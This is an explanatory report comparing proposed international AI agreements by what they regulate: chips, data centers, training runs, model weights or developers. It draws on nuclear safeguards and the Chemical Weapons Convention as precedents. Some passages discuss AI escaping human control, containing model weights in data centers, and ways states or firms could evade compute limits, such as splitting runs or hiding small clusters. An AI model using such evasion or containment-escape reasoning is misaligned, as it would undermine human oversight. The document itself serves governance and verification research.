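# Choosing what an AI agreement regulates: chips, data centers, training runs, models or developers

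## What it means to regulate an object, and the five candidates

An international AI agreement would be a treaty or less formal accord in which states accept limits on how they and the firms under their jurisdiction build and use AI systems. No such agreement is in force, but researchers and advocacy groups have published several drafts. These largely rely on controlling hardware, since the most capable AI models take thousands of specialized chips to build (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026).

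The drafters of an AI agreement have to decide early what its duties apply to. The agreement's aim is usually broad, such as preventing an AI system from escaping human control, but a duty has to apply to something narrower that one government can describe in a legal text and another can look for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) treats this as turning a governance goal into a rule about measurable properties of models, data and code.

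An agreement's regulated object is the thing its duties apply to. The five main candidates are chips, the data centers that house them, training runs (the computation that produces or changes a model), model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and developers (the organizations that build models).

### From chip to deployed model

Suppose OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sets out to build a new model. It first needs AI chips, which are processors that perform many simple arithmetic operations in parallel. Nvidia and a handful of other firms design them, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, fabricates almost all of the advanced logic chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make those chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory.

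The finished chips go into data centers, buildings that supply power, cooling and fast connections between chips. OpenAI rents most of its capacity. As of 2026 it rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Cloud companies would therefore be the first to bear a duty attached to data centers, while their tenants would bear one attached to training.

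The third candidate is the training run. A model is a network with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. During pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, engineers feed the model enormous quantities of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. Post-training then includes fine-tuning, which continues the training on narrower data, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalizes it for bad ones.

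The training run produces a file of weights. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware and software can run the model. OpenAI can keep the file on servers it controls and sell access, or publish it for download. After publication, the relevant actor at this step is whoever has a copy, and nobody can recall the copies.

Running a trained model to answer users' requests is called inference, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. To deploy the model, OpenAI adds filters, tools and an interface, and other companies build their own products on top of it. A single request takes little computation, but a popular model answers so many that the total can exceed the computation used in training by several orders of magnitude, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing capacity in 2025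 for inference and the other half for research and training. Both kinds of work can run on the same chips, so an inspector cannot tell from the number of chips in a building which kind is happening there.

The developer is the organization that connects the steps in this chain, not a step itself, and developers vary considerably in how many steps they cover. Google designs chips, owns data centers and trains models, but Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic do not own most of the computing capacity they use. Firms can also split the later steps, as when one company fine-tunes a model that another pre-trained.

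### Counting computation

Two units with similar names measure this activity. FLOP, for floating-point operations, is the total number of arithmetic steps in a computation. FLOP/s is the number of steps a chip can perform per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens FLOP to the distance a car has traveled, which makes FLOP/s its speed. Limits on training runs usually use FLOP, while limits on chips and data centers use FLOP/s.

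The total computation that chips perform is their speed multiplied by the time they run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the "MIRI draft"), proposes a halt to AI development beyond a certain scale. It measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, 989 trillion FLOP per second. Sixteen such chips perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second, or roughly 10^22 FLOP in a week at full speed. They would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and longer in practice because chips rarely sustain their rated speed.

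The MIRI draft requires approval for training runs above 10^22 FLOP, forbids runs above 10^24 FLOP, and limits unmonitored clusters to sixteen H100-equivalents. A cheater could in principle still do a forbidden run on one such cluster, but it would be extremely slow.

The H100-equivalent has no single agreed definition. The MIRI draft compares chips with the H100 by their speed on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI compares a chip's 8-bit speed with the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second, and substitutes the chip's 16-bit speed if it has no 8-bit mode. A chip without that mode that matched the H100 at 16 bits would therefore count as one unit under the draft and half a unit in Epoch AI's statistics. Chips also differ in memory, bandwidth and software, and Epoch AI calls its conversions approximate, though most accurate for training. A treaty would have to include its own definition.

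An agreement would also have to define which computation counts toward the total. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent. But Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, reported industry estimates of 10 to 20 percent for post-training, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that recent gains in capability came increasingly from post-training and from extra computation during use. The MIRI draft defines a training run more broadly, as any computation that optimizes a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This definition still excludes methods that get more out of a finished model during inference.

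### Object, trigger, duty-bearer and checkpoint

The drafter of an AI agreement has to choose four things separately, though discussions of such agreements often conflate them. Article IV of the MIRI draft, which bans large training runs, contains or depends on all four.

The regulated object is the training run. The trigger, the measured quantity that brings a run under the ban, is 10^24 FLOP. The duty-bearer, whoever must act, is the state. Each state promises to conduct no such runs and "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct them. The checkpoint, where other states check compliance, is mainly the chip. Article V requires states to put every "covered chip cluster", a connected set of AI chips above sixteen H100-equivalents, in a declared facility, a site they report to the other parties and open to inspection.

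Inspectors would count chips even if the rule is about training runs, because little of a run is visible from outside the machine. Chips are physical objects that a government can locate and withhold, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives this as one reason for building verification on computing hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how an inspector gets from chips to runs. The inspector finds the chips, sets aside the facilities that could not support a large run, and has the rest account for what their chips have been doing, until too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation.

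One thing can fill two of these roles. In the MIRI draft, chips are the checkpoint for the ban on training runs and also the object of a separate duty. A state that fails to declare a covered cluster breaks Article V even if the chips are idle.

Distinguishing the object from the trigger helps in judging objections. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticize a 2024 California bill that applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many leading ones at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly trained with less compute than that. This objection concerns the trigger, and a different number or a second criterion might meet it. They also imagine a developer that guards an algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign power steals it. Changing the trigger would not help in that case, because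 the failure does not concern any particular model. The law would need a different object, and Ball and Ramakrishnan favor the developer. The object and trigger can also be of different kinds. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a law could regulate everything a firm does once the firm has trained a single model above 10^26 FLOP.

Triggers also differ in what they set off. The MIRI draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP unless the treaty body authorizes an exception. Heim and Koessler want a threshold to serve only as a first filter, after which tests of the model's capabilities decide what the developer must do. Scher and colleagues would themselves rather limit capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training, so they limit computation, which can be measured in advance.

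Each object suggests its own triggers and, once a state turns the treaty into national law, its own set of people to bind:

| Regulated object | Possible trigger | Whom national law would bind |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Number of chips, or combined speed in H100-equivalents | Makers, sellers and owners |
| Data centers | Computing capacity or power draw of a site | The site's operator |
| Training runs | Total FLOP | The developer, perhaps also the cloud company |
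| Weights | FLOP spent on training, or results of capability tests | Anyone who holds a copy |
| Developers | Yearly spending on AI research or computing | The firm and its affiliates |

### Why the duty falls on states first

Only states are parties to such a treaty. OpenAI cannot join one, and the company usually cannot be charged with violating one until a legislature has made the violation an offense. In Article IV, each state therefore promises not to do what the treaty forbids and not to let anyone under its jurisdiction do it. The second promise commits the state to passing and enforcing laws. Scher and colleagues cite American precedents. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed an implementing act in 1998 and the Department of Commerce issued regulations for private firms. After the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, Congress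 amended the Clean Air Act.

Taiwan is an awkward case, because TSMC operates there and many governments do not recognize the island as a state. The MIRI draft borrows a solution from nuclear inspection. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

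An agreement that works through states requires two checks. The US government has to know what OpenAI is doing, and the Chinese government has to be satisfied that the US government knows and acts on it. Firms can help with the first check. Under one model that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, a developer notifies its government before a large run, and the company renting out the chips confirms the notification before it grants access. This gives little assurance to a rival government that trusts neither firm. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the problem of mutual verification out of their analysis. The MIRI draft addresses it by requiring that inspectors representing the United States and China both be present at the facility and approve in writing any run above 10^22 FLOP.

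### Four tests for a regulated object

Scher and Thiergart define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Whether other states can verify compliance depends on the size at which a rule applies as well as on the object it regulates. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly find a data center of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding it, whereas one of 100 fits inside a twelve-meter container. A rule on data centers is therefore verifiable at the larger size but close to unverifiable at the smaller one.

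This test is how a party acting in bad faith could evade the rule. In an agreement between major powers, that party may be a government with ample money and a capable intelligence service. Much depends on what a party must give up to evade the rule. Heim and Koessler argue that staying under a FLOP threshold defeats its own purpose, because a developer who trains with less computation, using the same algorithms, gets a weaker model. Better algorithms weaken that argument, as does any way of dividing one large run into several that look small. A firm can evade a spending threshold more easily, by spreading the spending over subsidiaries.

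One test of a rule is which dangers would remain lawful even if everyone complied with it. For instance, a ban on very large training runs does not cover small specialized models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points to biology and chemistry models that take very little computation to train and could be used to design toxic agents.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 is an arms-control precedent that closely matches a FLOP limit. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to conduct no underground nuclear test above 150 kilotons, so the object was an activity and the trigger was a measured quantity. Such a precedent is evidence that states can agree to this kind of rule and carry it out. It does not guarantee that the rule would achieve its purpose for AI, as Scher and colleagues concede about their own examples.

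## The main draft agreements and what each one regulates

### Caps on computation

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty set a numerical limit on an activity, and an early draft treaty for AI works similarly. Miotti and Wasil (2023) wrote the full text of a "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence" in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. The draft aims to keep anyone from building human-level AI or superintelligence (AI that exceeds human performance in most or all domains) until the international community is confident that it can control such systems.

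Under the text, states would prohibit AI systems that took more than 10^24 FLOP to develop. Anyone who develops or uses a system that took between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they follow safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. States would also report where they keep large concentrations of advanced hardware, although the text does not define "large". The parties would review the 10^24 FLOP threshold at least once a year, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed to build a dangerous system.

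Miotti and Wasil use the same upper threshold as the MIRI draft, but they ban the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems trained above it, while the MIRI draft bans the training runs. Suppose a university has downloaded a model that a company trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP before the agreement began. The MIRI draft would let the university keep running the model, but Miotti and Wasil's text, read literally, would require the university's government to forbid it even to keep the file. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models were already above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, and developers had published the weights of many of them. To enforce a ban on possession, governments would therefore have to look for files on private computers around the world.

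Miotti and Wasil also propose banning human-level AI and superintelligence, without setting a numerical threshold. This ban expresses the treaty's aim more directly than the compute cap does, but inspectors cannot measure compliance with it.

The treaty would enter into force 60 days after any two states ratified it, so in principle it could start without the United States or China. *Taking control* (2023), a companion paper by the same authors, proposes starting with national compute caps in the United States and the United Kingdom. The first country to adopt one would draft the international treaty, and a multinational organization called MAGIC would enforce the global cap.

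ControlAI, an advocacy group that Miotti founded, set out a longer plan in *A Narrow Path* (2024). Its first phase is a set of national laws and institutions meant to keep anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. The next phase adds international institutions, so that rivalry between states or a rogue developer does not undo the national measures. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) again argues for banning superintelligence itself.

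### Oversight instead of a ban

A compute threshold can also trigger scrutiny. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed earlier proposals and recommended a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty". The Existential Risk Observatory had first proposed such a treaty in an article for Time the year before, according to its *New AI safety treaty paper out*.

This proposal would let a developer exceed the compute threshold, but only under close oversight. Auditors would examine its models, information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. The compute threshold therefore only determines which projects face this oversight, which focuses on the model and the developer.

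This agreement is easier for a government to sign than a ban, since development continues as long as the institutes are satisfied. It is also harder to apply, because two rival governments can agree on how many operations a training run used and still disagree about whether the resulting risk is acceptable, especially if one is ahead and would lose more from a pause.

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international restriction on chips. National laws would regulate the most advanced AI according to the computation it uses, for example by requiring approval before development or reports on how data centers use their capacity. An International AI Agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would monitor these national regimes and make them consistent. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would restrict the spread of advanced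 chips, building on existing export controls, and would support the agency as the Non-Proliferation Treaty supports nuclear inspection.

Restricting the spread of chips mainly affects countries that import them. It gives other states much less influence over a country that designs its own chips or already has a large stock, so it would do little by itself to slow a race between the leading powers.

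### A halt on training, chips and research

Scher and colleagues wrote the MIRI draft in response to that race. They want to postpone superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of its Executive Council. The council would decide by consensus, so either country could block a decision. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor training runs and propose changes to the thresholds.

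Article I prohibits the development of superintelligence "by any means". The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, so under the draft, unauthorized development beyond the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A government therefore has to prove only that its rival broke the limits, not what the rival intended to build.

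The other main articles set out how to reach this goal. Besides limiting training runs and keeping chip clusters in declared facilities, states would track new chips from the factory onward, let inspectors verify what chips are doing, and restrict some AI research.

The draft restricts research because a fixed limit on computation weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a developer could match today's 10^24 FLOP run with 10^22 FLOP, which the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored could perform in about a week. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, the restricted areas would include training methods that greatly reduce the computation required. They would also include methods for training across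 scattered chips, which would make the hardware rules easier to evade.

The drafters acknowledge that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They also accept that their agreement would give up some beneficial AI capabilities and the American lead in AI, and that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it. They therefore propose to introduce it in stages. Under MIRI's plan, the United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would start to track the chips on its own territory. Later they would notify each other of major training runs, and only after that negotiate limits they could verify. National oversight of chips would thus begin well before any international rule restricted training.

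Enforcement begins with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. If these fail, or in an emergency, parties could carry out targeted cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. Because of the presumption about intent, a training run above the limit could in principle expose a data center to attack. The definition of a training run and the way inspectors count its FLOP would therefore matter a great deal. A state could leave the agreement after giving 12 months' notice, compared with six months in Miotti and Wasil's treaty. During the notice period, the coalition could act to ensure that the departing state did not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence.

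A second version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same limits on training runs and the same limit of sixteen H100-equivalents, but quite different institutions. An International Superintelligence Agency replaces the coalition's technical body. Its 15-member council has five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. If the agency does not respond within 30 days to a report of a planned run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the run is considered approved, whereas under the November 2025 draft it would be blocked.

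The two versions also define a chip cluster differently. The website's version uses only computing speed, while the November 2025 draft also includes any set of chips with more memory than sixteen H100s. The drafters added the memory limit to make it harder to spread a forbidden training run across many small clusters.

### A ceiling that rises

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters around Daniel Kokotajlo, published "AI 2040: Plan A", a year-by-year scenario of what the group thinks the United States should do, with supplements on implementation. Its central element is a joint regulatory regime with China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the design. The blog's author wrote some of Plan A but does not speak for the project.

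The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips by telling the few companies that design and make them to sell only to licensed customers. They would then find the existing chips and move nearly all of them into licensed data centers, though the project expects the search to miss about 1.5 percent. Each country could send auditors into the other's data centers, and monitoring equipment would show both sides what the chips were doing. Astral Codex Ten estimates that this equipment would take one to two years to get ready.

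Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would keep training and selling models inside these data centers, but only up to a capability ceiling. Both countries would raise the ceiling together and by the same amount. In the scenario, they advance quickly in the early 2030s, then pause mid-decade, when AI systems are about as capable as the most brilliant humans. They use those systems to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend, before allowing anything more powerful.

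Plan A and the MIRI draft both respond to the risk that better algorithms will make small clusters dangerous. The MIRI draft restricts research so that a halt can last. Plan A says that stopping algorithmic progress entirely could require authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown, so it aims to finish the work before that progress becomes a serious problem. It also raises the concern that a long agreement would collapse. Astral Codex Ten cites New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty that broke down in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years.

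Plan A's ceiling limits what models can do, so it faces the problem of predicting capabilities that led Scher and colleagues to limit FLOP instead. Overseers would presumably have to test models during and after training, and might discover too late that one had passed the ceiling.

This makes the data center more important in Plan A than in the MIRI draft, because it has to contain the models as well as give auditors a place to check the chips. Its outside network connections would be so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades, and guards would search everyone entering or leaving for storage devices. Astral Codex Ten notes that these precautions would not hold a true superintelligence, which is why the plan calls for a pause before that point.

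### Proposals from late 2026

Several proposals from the autumn of 2026 are based on something other than the number of chips or operations. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require the two countries to trust each other. Such a pact would need a precise list of warning signs, since they would serve the same purpose as the FLOP threshold in the MIRI draft.

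The law scholars Craig Martin and Michael Kelly proposed a two-part model in the journal Just Security. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that states can constrain the process of developing and deploying frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. The model therefore covers the use of finished systems as well as their training.

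*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve Chinese and Western researchers, focuses on how to check compliance with whatever the two countries agree to. It examines how governments can turn a broad goal into concrete claims that another country can check, and discusses three complementary approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. The researchers caution that some mechanisms are more mature than others and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research and testing.

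### Which objects carry the prohibition

Most of these drafts regulate several things at once. Training runs and model capabilities are hard to observe from outside, so the drafters usually prohibit or limit one thing and place duties on another, such as chips or data centers, to make cheating detectable.

A drawback of regulating several objects at once is that the limits depend on one another. If algorithms improve, lowering the FLOP threshold may not be enough, because a cluster once too small to matter could now complete a dangerous run. The MIRI draft therefore lets the head of the technical body change the training thresholds, the cluster limit and the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The changes lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves them.

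Five of the proposals divide the work as follows:

| Draft | What carries the prohibition or limit | What mainly helps to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence | AI systems, including their development, possession and use | Reports on large concentrations of chips |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Development above a compute threshold, which safety institutes can pause | Audits of models and of developers' security and governance |
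| Secure Chips Agreement | The spread of advanced chips | An international agency that monitors national regimes |
| MIRI draft | Training runs, undeclared chip clusters, unauthorized chip transfers and some research | Inspections of data centers, checks on chip use and interviews with researchers |
| Plan A | Models above the capability ceiling, and chips outside licensed data centers | Audits of data centers and chip factories, and chip sales records |

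## Materials, facilities, activities and delivery systems in nuclear and chemical treaties

Arms-control negotiators have faced the same choice of what to regulate since 1946. They wanted to stop states from building or using certain weapons, but finished weapons are usually small and kept secret, so negotiators looked for something related that other states could count or measure, such as plutonium, chemical plants, missile silos or the force of an underground explosion. Each option left something uncovered, and several treaties had to be strengthened after a state exploited the gap.

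### International ownership of dangerous activities

The earliest detailed plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, would have taken the most dangerous work entirely out of national control. The US State Department published it in March 1946. Historians usually call it the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who led the board of five consultants that wrote it. One of the five was Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory.

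The consultants rejected a simpler plan in which nations would promise not to make bombs, keep their own mines and plants, and admit inspectors. They expected it to fail because the same plants can produce fuel for a reactor and explosive for a bomb. An inspector would have to work out what the owner intended, and every nation would go on suspecting its rivals.

They therefore sorted the industry by activity. Mining uranium, separating its explosive isotope (uranium-235) and producing plutonium in quantity counted as dangerous, and only an international Atomic Development Authority would be allowed to do them. Nations would keep the safer work, such as using radioactive isotopes in medicine, partly under license from the authority.

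Violations would then have been easy to recognize. If no nation may run a uranium enrichment plant, any national plant is a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The MIRI draft similarly presumes that unauthorized training beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence, although it leaves data centers with companies and states.

International ownership would not have stopped a government from seizing the authority's plants on its own territory. The consultants therefore proposed spreading the plants among countries, so that a seizure would give no nation a great advantage and would warn the others in time to react. The plan also depended on correctly separating safe activities from dangerous ones, and the consultants were too hopeful that adding other isotopes could make plutonium useless for bombs.

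Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a tougher version of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan to the United Nations in June 1946, with punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal, which would have required it to open its territory to inspectors while the United States still held its bombs.

### Nuclear safeguards account for material

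The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, left nuclear plants under national control. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to make or acquire any, and agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. The agency set out the standard terms for these checks in *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known to specialists as INFCIRC/153.

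Tracking material was sensible because nobody can make a nuclear bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are hard to produce and possible to measure. It also suited countries such as West Germany and Japan, which had large nuclear industries and did not want foreign inspectors moving freely through them. INFCIRC/153 requires the agency to keep its requests for information to a minimum and to concentrate on the stages at which material could readily be made into a weapon.

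Full safeguards procedures begin when nuclear material is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment and leaves the plant or process stage that produced it. The material then stays under safeguards until someone uses it up, dilutes it beyond use or transfers it to another state's responsibility. Safeguards do not apply to uranium in a mine or an ore-processing plant, although states must report certain exports and imports of it. A state can ask for small exemptions, up to a total of one kilogram of plutonium or its equivalent in enriched uranium.

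The method resembles bookkeeping. Each state divides its nuclear plants into "material balance areas", which are zones where the operator can measure everything that enters and leaves. From time to time the operator also measures what is there, and the IAEA checks the result:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 180. The books should show 520 kilograms. If the operator finds 517, 3 kilograms are unaccounted for.

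A shortfall in a plant's plutonium accounts does not prove that anyone took the material, because instruments are imprecise and some plutonium sticks to the inside of pipes. At a plant that processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a 1 percent error could hide the loss of 80 kilograms, enough for several bombs. Under INFCIRC/153, inspectors therefore back up the accounts with containment and surveillance, such as seals that show tampering.

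The IAEA uses the "significant quantity" to decide how closely to inspect nuclear material. Its 2022 safeguards glossary defines this as the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded, allowing for losses in processing. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent uranium-235. For less enriched uranium it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, because the material needs further enrichment before it can be used in an explosive.

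A significant quantity sets the sensitivity of inspections, not the amount of material a state may divert. A state that diverts 5 kilograms of plutonium to a weapon violates its agreement, even though the significant quantity is 8 kilograms. The FLOP limits in the AI drafts are different because training below them is lawful.

Nuclear safeguards take into account how quickly a state could turn a material into bomb components, as well as the material's weight. The IAEA estimates that a prepared state could do this in seven to ten days with plutonium metal, one to three weeks with pure plutonium oxide, one to three months with plutonium in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months with low-enriched uranium. Inspectors need to check a material more often if a state could use it more quickly.

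Critics think the agency's quantities are too large. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, published by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, analysts from the Natural Resources Defense Council repeat their proposal to cut the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, which would lower the plutonium figure to about 1 kilogram. If they are right, a state could divert enough plutonium for a bomb and still pass an inspection designed to find 8 kilograms. However, a large plant might not be able to measure its stock precisely enough to meet the stricter standard.

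Iran shows that the method depends on access. After the June 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities, the IAEA reminded Iran that the agency aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, and that a check of the declared stock was already overdue (IAEA, 2026). In January 2026 it wrote that without declarations and access it could not conclude that no material had gone missing. A later IAEA (2026) report says Iran replied that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable. Inspectors in that position still have the old accounts but do not know where the uranium is now.

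Safeguards also leave some worrying conduct lawful. A state may enrich uranium and stockpile it as long as it reports doing so, and it may withdraw from the NPT on three months' notice, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003. INFCIRC/153 lets a state remove material from safeguards for a military use other than weapons, such as submarine reactor fuel.

### What the accounts missed in Iraq

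Iraq was a party to the NPT and had a safeguards agreement. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research center twice a year. Thorne (1992), a former agency official who led one of the postwar inspections, writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the inspectors on these visits saw two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. These took up little more than a quarter of the site.

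After the war, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear program and gave the agency much wider access. The first team quickly found most of the uranium fuel that had been under safeguards, although the Iraqis had moved the used fuel during the bombing and buried it in farmland. The accounts were therefore largely accurate for the material they covered.

Iraq's weapons program had mainly used other material at other sites. Iraq admitted to having nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. Some came from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and some was a by-product of making fertilizer from Iraqi phosphate ore. At Tarmiya, a uranium enrichment plant that Iraq had declared to be a transformer factory, inspectors noticed a huge electricity supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets.

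The plant used calutrons, which separate isotopes with large electromagnets. The United States had used them in the Second World War and then abandoned them for a more efficient method. The inspectors had come to Iraq looking mainly for centrifuges. Thorne concluded that inspectors should not rule out a method because it is old or uneconomic, since a government that wants a bomb may not care much about cost.

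Iraq's nuclear program was far more advanced than almost anyone had suspected, according to Hirsch (2004). It was still some way from success, and *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of agency reports, records no sign that Iraq had built a weapon or produced more than a few grams of weapon-usable material. Iraq later admitted that in 1990 it had begun a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel, but the war interrupted this work. The inspectors had known exactly how much of this fuel there was, but that alone would not have kept Iraq from using it between visits.

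INFCIRC/153 covered the hidden uranium, because it applies to all nuclear material in peaceful activities, whether or not the state declares it. But routine inspectors could go only to agreed "strategic points". To request a special inspection elsewhere, the agency needed some reason to suspect a particular place. It then had to consult the state, and if the state objected, the agency's governing board had to act. The IAEA acknowledges in an account of its strengthened safeguards that, in practice, the system had focused mainly on what states declared.

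The agency responded with the *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), or Additional Protocol, which keeps the accounts of material and adds information about activities and places. A state must describe every building on its nuclear sites, which would have covered the rest of Tuwaitha. It must report its uranium mines and concentration plants, and any research on the nuclear fuel cycle that it funds or controls, even research that uses no nuclear material. The state must also list the places that manufacture certain equipment, including centrifuge parts and the electromagnetic separators that Iraq had used.

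Inspectors may visit many of these places with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the same site. They can also ask to take environmental samples, such as dust or water, at any location they specify. Enrichment and reprocessing leave traces, so a sample can reveal undeclared work.

The protocol excludes basic scientific research and forbids the agency to check all the new information "mechanistically or systematically". The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* explains that states adopt the protocol voluntarily. A government with something to hide can decline, although doing so may attract attention.

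### Chemical weapons: a ban on purposes and inspections by list

Plutonium has few civilian uses, but many lethal chemicals are ordinary industrial goods. Factories use phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War, to make plastics. A treaty that banned every such substance would shut down much of the chemical industry, while a ban on a fixed list would encourage states to develop new chemicals that weren't on it.

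The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. The convention defines a chemical weapon mainly by purpose. Under Article II, toxic chemicals are chemical weapons unless they are intended for permitted purposes, such as industry, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons, and their types and quantities fit those purposes. Lawyers call this rule the general-purpose criterion.

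The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by purpose. A waterworks may hold tonnes of chlorine, but a soldier who releases it over a town is using a chemical weapon, even though chlorine is on none of the convention's lists. The definition also covers substances invented after the convention was negotiated.

Inspectors cannot check the purpose of every chemical, so the convention adds three lists, called schedules, for verification. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no civilian use, Schedule 2 contains dangerous ones with some commercial use, and Schedule 3 contains those that industry makes in large amounts. States must declare plant sites that handle more than a certain amount per year, and the OPCW inspects sites above a threshold that is often higher.

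| Chemicals | Examples | Declaration threshold per year | Routine inspection threshold per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | 100 grams at a medical or research facility; no minimum for work on protection | The same |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in dyes and for making mustard gas | 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kilograms, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
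| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes for one containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

A state may hold Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and never more than one tonne of them in total.

The row for other organic chemicals covers plants that make nothing on the schedules. India's national authority for the convention (NACWC) sets out the declaration thresholds for them. According to UK government guidance (2016), these plants matter because they are versatile. A factory that makes a phosphorus-based pesticide may already have much of the equipment it needs to make a nerve agent. For these sites, the convention in effect regulates a capability, using tonnes of output as a rough measure.

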